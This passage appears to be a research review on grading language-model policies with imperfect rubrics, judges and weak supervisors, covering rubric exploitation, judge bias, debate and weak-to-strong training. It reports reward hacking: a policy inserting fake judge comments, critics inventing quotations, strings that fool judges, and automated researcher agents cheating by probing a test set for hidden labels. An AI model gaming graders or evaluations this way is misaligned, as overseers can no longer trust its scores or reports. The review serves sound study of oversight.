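### What the rubric leaves out

The strong grader made few mistakes, yet the medical policy trained on its grades arguably got worse. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. A better grader cannot fix this, because the judges applying the rubric were already the best available.

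The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 9% was on being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As the policy met more "include" criteria, its answers contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the policy seems to have made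 more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The size of this reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told judges who had no rubric to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. On HealthBench questions, those judges preferred the original model in only 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Using a stronger grader also reduced the drop in overall quality in medicine, from 2.26 points to 0.95.

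Adding criteria for what to avoid requires someone to anticipate the mistakes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing such criteria from model-written rubrics left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2, and the researchers suspect that models are poor at predicting important failures. Some omissions do less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete rubrics lowered scores only gradually, whereas rubrics with reversed criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9. Omissions may do more damage when they are systematic, as they were in these medical rubrics.

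### How the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum is also to blame. A 4B policy trained on medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind it had trained on. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

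The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. As in the bicarbonate example, the gain can compensate for the loss, but here the balance is much more favorable to the policy.

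They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts combined:

| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that earn credit only if all are met | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |

Changing how the scores were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Summing can't be the whole explanation, because a version that rewrote each rubric as a single all-or-nothing requirement still ended at 36.9, far below the untrained model. Omissions could account for some of the remaining loss.

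The effect also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, scores on a separate set of comparable criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy a long time to find the rubric's weaknesses, so some researchers vary it. The method in *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. For the 8B policy, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peak score rose less, from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and by about two points in science. Dropout mostly reduced the decline after the peak, which a developer could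 also do by stopping training at the right time.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report that adding criteria gradually raised the ceiling. Their 4B policy wrote short fiction, and a frozen copy of the original model compared its stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, they added a criterion to the rubric and gave it half of the total weight, dividing the rest equally among the older criteria.

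With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the policy levelled off early, winning about 55% to 65% of comparisons with the untrained model. With the growing rubric, it was still improving after 1,000 steps and won about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The two setups differ in both pairwise judging and the gradual addition of criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

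Motwani and colleagues also tried the method on medical questions. It improved on the original model by 25.4% on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, the kind on which performance suffered so much under the weighted sum.

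## How can anyone tell that a policy has passed its grader?

Motwani and colleagues' fiction writer is one of the few policies that people have compared directly with its grader. The grader was a frozen copy of the original model, so readers who preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's also preferred them to what the grader would have written. Most papers compare a policy with the model it started from or report the scores it was given, and neither shows whether the policy is better at the task than its grader.

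### Three different claims

"The policy has passed its grader" can mean any of these:

- The policy solves more tasks than the grader would solve by itself.
- The policy is right in cases where the grader marks it wrong.
- The grader gives the policy's answers higher scores than it gives its own.

Suppose the grader solves 60 of 100 problems and the policy solves 50. The grader accepts 80% of right answers from either model. It accepts 30% of its own wrong answers but 60% of the policy's, which are more convincing. The policy then scores 40 + 30 = 70, while the grader's own answers score 48 + 12 = 60. The grader also rejects 10 of the policy's right answers. The second and third claims are both true of this policy, yet it solves fewer problems than its grader.

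To show that a policy solves more tasks than its grader, researchers must have both models attempt the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. The grader must work without any reference answers or rubrics it had while grading, and something other than the grader must decide which answers are right. The test also has to be large. Suppose the policy alone is right on 15% of tasks and the grader alone is right on 10%, which gives the policy a 5-point lead. With 400 tasks, the standard error of that lead is about 2.5 points, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance.

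Finding correct answers that the grader rejected requires true labels for a sample of its rejections. Such answers show that the grader discourages some good work, but not that the policy has passed it, because any imperfect grader also rejects correct answers from weak policies. A higher score from the grader is the easiest evidence to get, since it requires only the grader, but it is also the weakest, because a policy can raise its score by exploiting the grader's errors.

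### Why the grader cannot settle the matter

If the grader's own answers serve as the answer key, the grader scores 100% and no policy can score higher. A more accurate policy may even score lower than a less accurate one. Suppose the grader is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Policies A and B also get those questions right, plus enough others to reach 90% and 95%. A agrees with the grader on that 80% and on the 10% that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. B and the grader are both wrong on only 5%, so B scores 85%, and a perfect policy would score 80%.

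Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking always reverses in this way when the questions have two possible answers and every policy correctly answers every question the grader gets right. Real models meet these conditions only roughly. When they used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank ten leading models on a broad knowledge test, the order changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

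A grader that reads each answer and gives a verdict can err in the other direction and overrate a strong model, because it misses more of that model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that one 72B grader rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and 17% of a strong one's. If both models are right 40% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of right answers, the weak model scores 57% and the strong one 88%.

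In general, the gap between a policy's score and its true accuracy π is

$$\text{score} - \pi = F(1-\pi) - N\pi$$

where *F* and *N* are again the grader's false positive and false negative rates on that policy's answers. If a grader agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its mistakes could all be wrong acceptances for one policy and all wrong rejections for another. The first policy's score would be 15 points too high and the second's 15 points too low, so a true difference of up to 30 points could disappear or reverse. Leading models often differ by only a few points. Without further assumptions, ranking them reliably would take a grader that agrees with the truth more than 99% of the time on every model's answers.

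### How many true labels a judge can save

A developer can correct a judge's bias by having it grade a very large number of answers and getting true labels for a small random sample of them. Suppose 81% of the labelled answers are right, and the judge accepts 62% of the labelled answers but only 60% of all answers. This gap suggests that the policy happened to do unusually well on the labelled sample, so the developer lowers the estimate of the policy's accuracy below 81%. How far to lower it depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the true labels.

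Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove a limit on how much any such method can help. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the judge can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

no matter how many answers it grades. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the policy is right. The factor is then at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many true labels as without a judge.

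If a policy is right 80% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 80% of the time but provides no information. A real judge with the same accuracy can be more useful, but it misjudges as many answers as the policy gets wrong. Measuring the judge's error rate is then nearly as much work as measuring the policy's.

Suppose a judge catches every wrong answer from this policy but also rejects a quarter of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it correctly rejects 200 and wrongly rejects another 200, so it agrees with the true labels on 800. Here ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6, so 625 true labels with the judge are as informative as 1,000 without it. The best correction moves the estimate by half the difference between the judge's two acceptance rates, so the 81% above becomes 80%. If the policy were right 98% of the time, and the judge again caught every wrong answer and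 rejected an equal number of right ones, the developer would need about 510 true labels instead of 1,000.

Measured savings were usually smaller. On the knowledge test and a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings improved when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the factor then slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5 points less accurate than its judge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions, including a crowd of human raters.

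The limit on how far a judge can reduce the number of labels depends on how well it recognizes right answers, not on how well it solves the tasks. A judge that makes half as many mistakes in grading as the policy makes in answering could reduce the number by up to a factor of 4. A model that is weak at solving Sudoku puzzles might still grade them that accurately, because solutions are easy to check. But as a policy improves, its accuracy can exceed the judge's grading accuracy, so the judge becomes less useful around the time a developer most wants to know whether the policy has passed it.

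### Stronger judges and panels

Researchers often use a stronger reference judge as a substitute for true labels, but which judge is stronger depends on the test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges on three benchmarks, and a different model came first on each. Moving from a 1.7B to a 4B Qwen3 judge raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46.3% to 61.7%, but further increases in size brought smaller and less consistent gains. Successive releases of MiniMax models showed no reliable improvement.

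A stronger judge may also add little when the policy is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a 7B model as filters for mathematics answers. The difference between the two judges narrowed as the models writing the answers improved, because both judges missed more of the mistakes. Liu and colleagues' policies also deceived a reference judge that was not used to train them.

Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models' answers to questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

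Their measure of similarity builds on a simple idea:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for accuracy.

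A policy that shares a model family with its grader, or was trained on the grader's verdicts, may get undeserved credit from a reference judge that resembles the grader. Goel, Strüber and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and found that models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They did not test policies trained on a grader's verdicts.

Shared mistakes also weaken panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as the truth. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges are worth

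$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the nine judges | 67.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% |
| Majority of the nine | 72.0% |
| Predicted majority if errors were independent | 94.0% |

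The panel was better than a typical member but no better than the best one. A developer would need true labels to know which judge was best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time if their errors had been independent. Having the judges reason first made their errors slightly more correlated.

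Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More sophisticated ways to combine votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Results were similar on two related datasets and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, where the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The correlation may differ for essays or proofs, which Kohli did not test. If the correlation were the same for rubric criteria, the three-judge panel used to measure the exploitation rate would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

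### Human experts and hidden answers

Human errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although this assumes the annotators are interchangeable. Experts are also the most natural judges of work that has no answer key, such as the research plans on which a policy outperformed its grader, a frozen copy of itself.

But expert verdicts are hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human evaluators assess models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Once the original experts were no longer available, adding newer models would mean repeating the whole study. Experts can also be too weak for the task. Persuasive answers misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and researchers judging safety proposals for *TASTE* initially agreed with one another only slightly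 more often than they would have by chance.

Hard tasks with known answers provide the cleanest evidence that a policy solves more tasks than its grader. The researcher hides the answers from both models, has both attempt the tasks, and has the grader judge the policy's attempts. Zhou and colleagues used a similar design. The same data can show how often the policy is right when the grader rejects its answer.

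The software that compares answers with the key can still distort the result. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, which had been rewritten in equivalent forms. A policy trained to format its answers for such a checker could appear to pass a grader that solves just as many problems. The problems may also have appeared in the models' pretraining data. A lead on problems with short, checkable answers may not carry over to essays or research, where developers rely on model graders because no key exists.

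An evaluator can sometimes find mistakes without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for judgments that contradict each other. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards, and GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse in some later years, which a record can't do. At least one of the conflicting judgments must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. But a policy can be consistent and wrong, so consistency doesn't show that it has passed its grader.

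### What a study should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for reinforcement learning with imperfect graders. The main items are:

| | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Exact version and settings, with the grader used for final testing listed separately | Changing how software extracts the final answer can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points |
| Grading errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and the results of attempts to fool the grader | The policy's answers change during training |
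| Training | A trusted score beside the reward, the final and best checkpoints, several runs, and success over many attempts as well as one | Several central results in the field rest on one run |
| Testing | More than one model family, random-reward and format-reward baselines, new problems, and results for each problem | In one set of runs, models lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose |
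| Data | Checked answer keys, and the release of verdicts and code | Wrong keys can reward wrong answers |

For policies graded by their own majority answer, the protocol includes measuring the accuracy of both the rewards and the majority answers, because the two can differ greatly. In one study, 37% of the majority answers but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive no reward.

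A study that followed the whole protocol could show whether a policy had really improved, but not whether it had passed its grader, because the protocol does not include scoring the grader on the test tasks. The existing evidence is also hard to generalize from, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and few policies had more than 32B parameters.

### What simulated weak supervisors can show

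In a simulation of weak supervision, researchers have true labels for the final test, so they can measure directly whether the student surpassed its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues did this with supervisors of 1B to 3B parameters and students of 7B to 9B, averaging over 12 pairs and 15 language tasks.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
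| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The student passed its supervisor by 3.3 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 46%. But the supervisor, though smaller, had already trained on the task and started 4.1 points ahead of the student. A simulation of people supervising a far more capable model would need a student that starts ahead of its supervisor.

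True labels also show where the student's gains came from. The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on true labels got right, so it must have drawn on its own abilities there. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on true labels got wrong, which suggests that it learned something new from the supervisor. The "ceiling" set by true labels is therefore not a strict upper limit on what a student can learn.

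Students gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy). If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar, experiments with today's small supervisors may overstate how much a future student would gain from a model supervisor. A simulation with two language models can't show whether human supervisors would differ from the student in more useful ways or whether, as Burns and colleagues feared, the student would have learned to imitate human mistakes in pretraining.

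Simulations can still rule out training methods. If a method fails when researchers know the gap between student and supervisor and have an answer key to diagnose the failure, there is little reason to trust it when they have neither. Researchers can also use a simulation to test an evaluation method. They can hide the true labels, have a weak judge or a panel decide whether the student has surpassed its supervisor, and then compare that verdict with the labels.

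Success is harder to extrapolate. Every simulation uses tasks that people or programs can already grade, so it cannot include a mistake that no available judge would recognize. If a method kept succeeding as the gap between grader and policy widened, it would be more plausible that the method also works when no judge can recognize the mistakes, but that conclusion would still depend on those mistakes resembling the ones researchers could check.

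## What makes a weak grader's supervision better?

Researchers also use simulations to find which training methods improve weak supervision. Some methods make better use of the judgments a weak model already gives. Others help the weak model judge, or add a small amount of reliable information from another source.

### Choosing which labels to trust

A student would do better if a developer could train it only on the answers that its weak teacher got right. The teacher's confidence doesn't reliably identify these answers, because models are often confident when they are wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network, called a trust function, to predict whether an answer is correct, using the teacher's hidden state at the last token of the answer. The network learns from a labelled dataset, then scores the teacher's answers on an unlabelled dataset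 of the same kind. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

In one test, a 1B teacher answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Its 13B student scored far higher even before training.

| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| A random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% |
| The teacher's most trusted labels | 80.9% |
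| True labels | 81.2% |

The performance gap recovered (PGR), which is measured from the teacher's accuracy, is 83% for the random selection and 99% for the trusted one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the student's starting point, which gives 12% and 96%.

In mathematics, the selected answers served as an answer key for GRPO. Training on trusted answers from a 1.7B teacher raised an 8B student's score on AIME problems from 18.9% to 26.6%. The student reached 26.0% when the selection ignored trust and 27.4% with true answers. This is a weak test of the selection because Qwen models tolerate many wrong labels in mathematics, as Rahman and colleagues found.

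On chess puzzles, a 14B student scored 44.1% when trained on a 0.6B teacher's moves that a trust function had selected, and 39.9% when trained on the same number of correct moves. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Using each student as the teacher of the next larger one raised the 14B student's score to 48.2%. But a 13B student from another model family scored 41.5% with trusted moves and 54.5% with correct ones, so trusted moves don't always work nearly as well as correct ones.

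A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. With a small sample of true labels from the new task, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error rate among the labels above a given trust score. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of checked labels above that score and *r̂* is the share of them that are wrong. If 5% of 1,000 checked labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, the true rate is at most about 8.9%. In the paper's example, a limit of 10% let the developer keep 16.1% of the labels. The guarantee holds for a score chosen in advance, and it weakens if the developer tries many scores and picks the best.

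Trust functions worked poorly when the kind of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. They also addressed only a fixed teacher's ordinary mistakes, not mistakes a student could learn to exploit, because the selection happened before the student trained.

### Leaving out labels the student doesn't need

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, look at the student's knowledge instead of the teacher's. Using other datasets with true labels, they train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a slightly adjusted weak label:

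$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{average label of similar questions}$$

If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and similar questions average 0.9, the new label is 0.36. The adjustment can therefore reverse only labels that were close to 0.5.

With a 1.8B teacher and a 14B student, the PGR rose from 45% to 71% on science questions and from 21% to 45% on a test of commonsense reading. On a third dataset it reached 41%, barely ahead of the best competing method at 40%. The gain on commonsense reading depended on the student's own answers, since the PGR fell back to 21% without them. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which also uses the student's answers but without first checking whether they are reliable, also reached 21% on that test.

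A simpler method gives more weight to labels the teacher is confident about. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 0.5B model labelled preferences for 7B and 14B students. Another preference model scored the students, and weighting the labels by confidence raised their average score only from 55.8% to 56.6%.

### Combining several weak teachers

A teacher becomes less reliable on data unlike its own training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had AlexNet label photographs from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images corrupted in 19 ways, such as by adding noise. For 11 of the corruptions, the stronger student trained on those labels ended up less accurate than AlexNet.

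The proposed remedy, RAVEN, trains a student on a weighted blend of several teachers' labels, alternating between fitting the student to the blend and adjusting the weights to bring the blend closer to the student. For example, if one teacher gives a class a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.2, and the student currently gives it 0.8, putting more weight on the first teacher brings the blend closer to the student. Early in training, this could reinforce the student's mistakes, so RAVEN starts with equal weights and uses only the examples on which all the teachers agree.

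Jeon and colleagues tested ways of combining weak teachers on three image datasets, where the teachers had trained on pictures from other cameras, hospitals or periods. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 1.8% with one teacher, 10.4% with three equally weighted teachers and 16.1% with learned weights. Switching from equal to learned weights raised accuracy only from 49.7% to 51.5%, though Jeon and colleagues describe it as a 55% improvement, which is the relative increase in PGR. In a test on preferences, teachers trained to recognize helpful answers labelled answers for harmlessness, and learned weights raised the PGR from 41% to 59%.

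RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without seeing any true labels. The proof by Li and Cai implies that this cannot always work. If most of the teachers share a mistake, the student can learn it, and the weights then favour the teachers that made it. The teachers in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and people who supervise a model may share more or fewer mistakes than those teachers did.

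*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies the same idea to graders. It introduces Weaver, which combines weak verifiers to choose among a model's repeated answers. Correlated errors like those Kohli measured would limit how much any such combination helps.

### Giving the judge a critic

Even modest help with judging could determine whether training improves a policy or makes it worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. A reference answer or a rubric can provide some of this help, as the medical experiments showed, but someone has to write it.

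In a debate, another model points out flaws in an answer before a weaker judge decides. Early experiments tested whether this helped the judge but did not train the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate worked when the debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge. The gains were smaller in a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, in which weak judges assessed stronger models on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

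Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. Judges read either the author's defence of an answer alone or the defence and a critic's comments, then labelled the answer right or wrong. The answers were to programming and logic problems. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points under the main prompts. With the critic, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as without it.

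For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. There, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often after a critic had spoken. Letting the two sides reply to each other gave no further benefit in any pair. With only five pairs, the link between the critic's ability and the benefit is still a hypothesis. The study also did not train a policy on the labels.

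Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve competition mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each answer eight times without a reference answer. The solver's reward was the fraction of judgments that approved the answer, and the critic received the remainder. With six approvals, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

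| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true labels can't tell when to stop training.

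The experiment also provides unusually direct evidence that a policy can outperform its grader. The judge model solved 66.7% of the same validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and surpassed it with or without a critic, as measured against an answer key not used in training. But the two models have similar designs and training data, and the policy had more potential from the start.

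The researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words to test whether debate could make up for a weaker judge. A critic still improved the judge's accuracy, and letting the solver reply raised it further, nearly to the level of the normal judge with a critic. But in the debates, the critic invented quotations, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

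The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They suspect that players will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge. Debate is also slower, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. Critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic.

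### Making answers easier to check

A developer can also train the policy to write answers that a small verifier can check. In a prover-verifier game, a model learns to write convincing correct solutions and, in a second role, convincing wrong ones, while the verifier learns to tell them apart. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution the model writes and rejects every wrong one that anyone could write.

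Kirchner and colleagues applied this to school mathematics in 2024. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the team's checkable model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's team called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss by splitting the work between a solver and a translator. The solver learns to solve problems, and the translator rewrites its solutions so that a 1.5B verifier can check them, keeping the final answer. The solver scored 57.0%, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. Their version of the original game scored 22.3%, though part of that shortfall may be because they didn't let the model reason before writing its solution.

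The convincing wrong solutions took longer to find in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. However, the verifier needs true answers to learn from. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and two rounds on school mathematics are weak evidence about problems that the verifier could not follow at all.

### Advice instead of grades

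A weak model may be able to give useful advice about an answer it can't grade reliably. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model writes an answer, a weak model comments on it, and the strong model revises. The researchers keep the comments that are relevant and lead to a correct revision. They then train the strong model to assign, without seeing the comment, the same token probabilities it would assign with the comment in view. They repeat this with fresh answers so that the comments address the model's current mistakes.

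A 14B model with a 3.8B critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on an instruction-following test. On a test of only 121 difficult science questions, a 4B model with a 1.7B critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten.

It is unclear how much the weak model's advice contributed. Before training, revising after a comment raised the 14B model's score on the instruction test from 61.6% to 72.1%. But when Jin and colleagues reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score still rose to 68.3%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the second attempt, but they did not report scores for revision without a comment. Their filter also uses the correct answers, so the training does not rely on weak supervision alone.

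### Adding a little truth

A small number of reliable labels can help a lot if the problems to label are chosen well. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained policies on the policies' own majority answers. Adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented the usual collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 260 of 1,000 problems. Labeling 200 of the problems at random would correct about 52 of those mistakes and confirm about 148 answers that were already right. Labeling only problems where the majority answer is wrong would correct 200. No real method can target that well, because a policy's answers are often just as consistent when they are wrong as when they are right.

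A program can sometimes replace a bought label. In another study in the survey, the majority answer counted only if it passed a formal proof check in the language Lean. Training this way worked about as well as training on true answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 for one model. An unreliable tool can help too. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that one tool-based verifier accepted were correct, yet giving those answers extra votes beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected made training worse.

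When a rule-based checker rejects correct answers in unusual formats, a small model can recheck the rejections. Suppose the checker that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 10.4% of right ones is paired with a model that accepts 80% of those rejected right answers, but also 5% of wrong ones. *J* would rise from 0.90 to 0.93. In a real test, a 1.5B model used this way added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The researchers didn't report how many wrong answers it accepted, which matters because a policy might learn to produce such answers.

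Reliable checks may have to be frequent when an exploit is severe, as with Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger.

### Retraining the grader

Retraining lets a grader learn from the mistakes that the current policy exploits. Shao and colleagues updated their proof verifier as the policy improved. Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test, in which researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets.

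A new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. A developer would therefore need to keep searching and retraining, and would need a reliable way to recognize wrong acceptances. Older tricks should also stay in the training data, or the grader may become vulnerable to them again. To prevent this, Kim and Lee train each new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds.

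### Methods found by automated researchers

AI agents have also searched for better ways to train on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They used a 0.5B teacher to train a 4B student to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the gap on this kind of task, called reward modelling.

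Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and achieved a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and combines the teacher's label with the untrained student's prediction. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule still gives A a 61% chance. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, A's chance falls to 37%. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then updates them using the student's improved predictions.

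Another method keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation, and has a PGR of 0.75. A label may fit well, for instance, because similar examples have the same label. Like the paraphrases in the film reviews, these similar examples help separate correct labels from mistakes.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that suited the test set. Some cheated by changing one prediction at a time and inferring the true label from the change in score, or by running programs to see whether they worked instead of using the teacher's labels. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the results on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97.

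Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging mathematics answers and 0.47 in judging code, about twice the human result on code. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much poorer on code.

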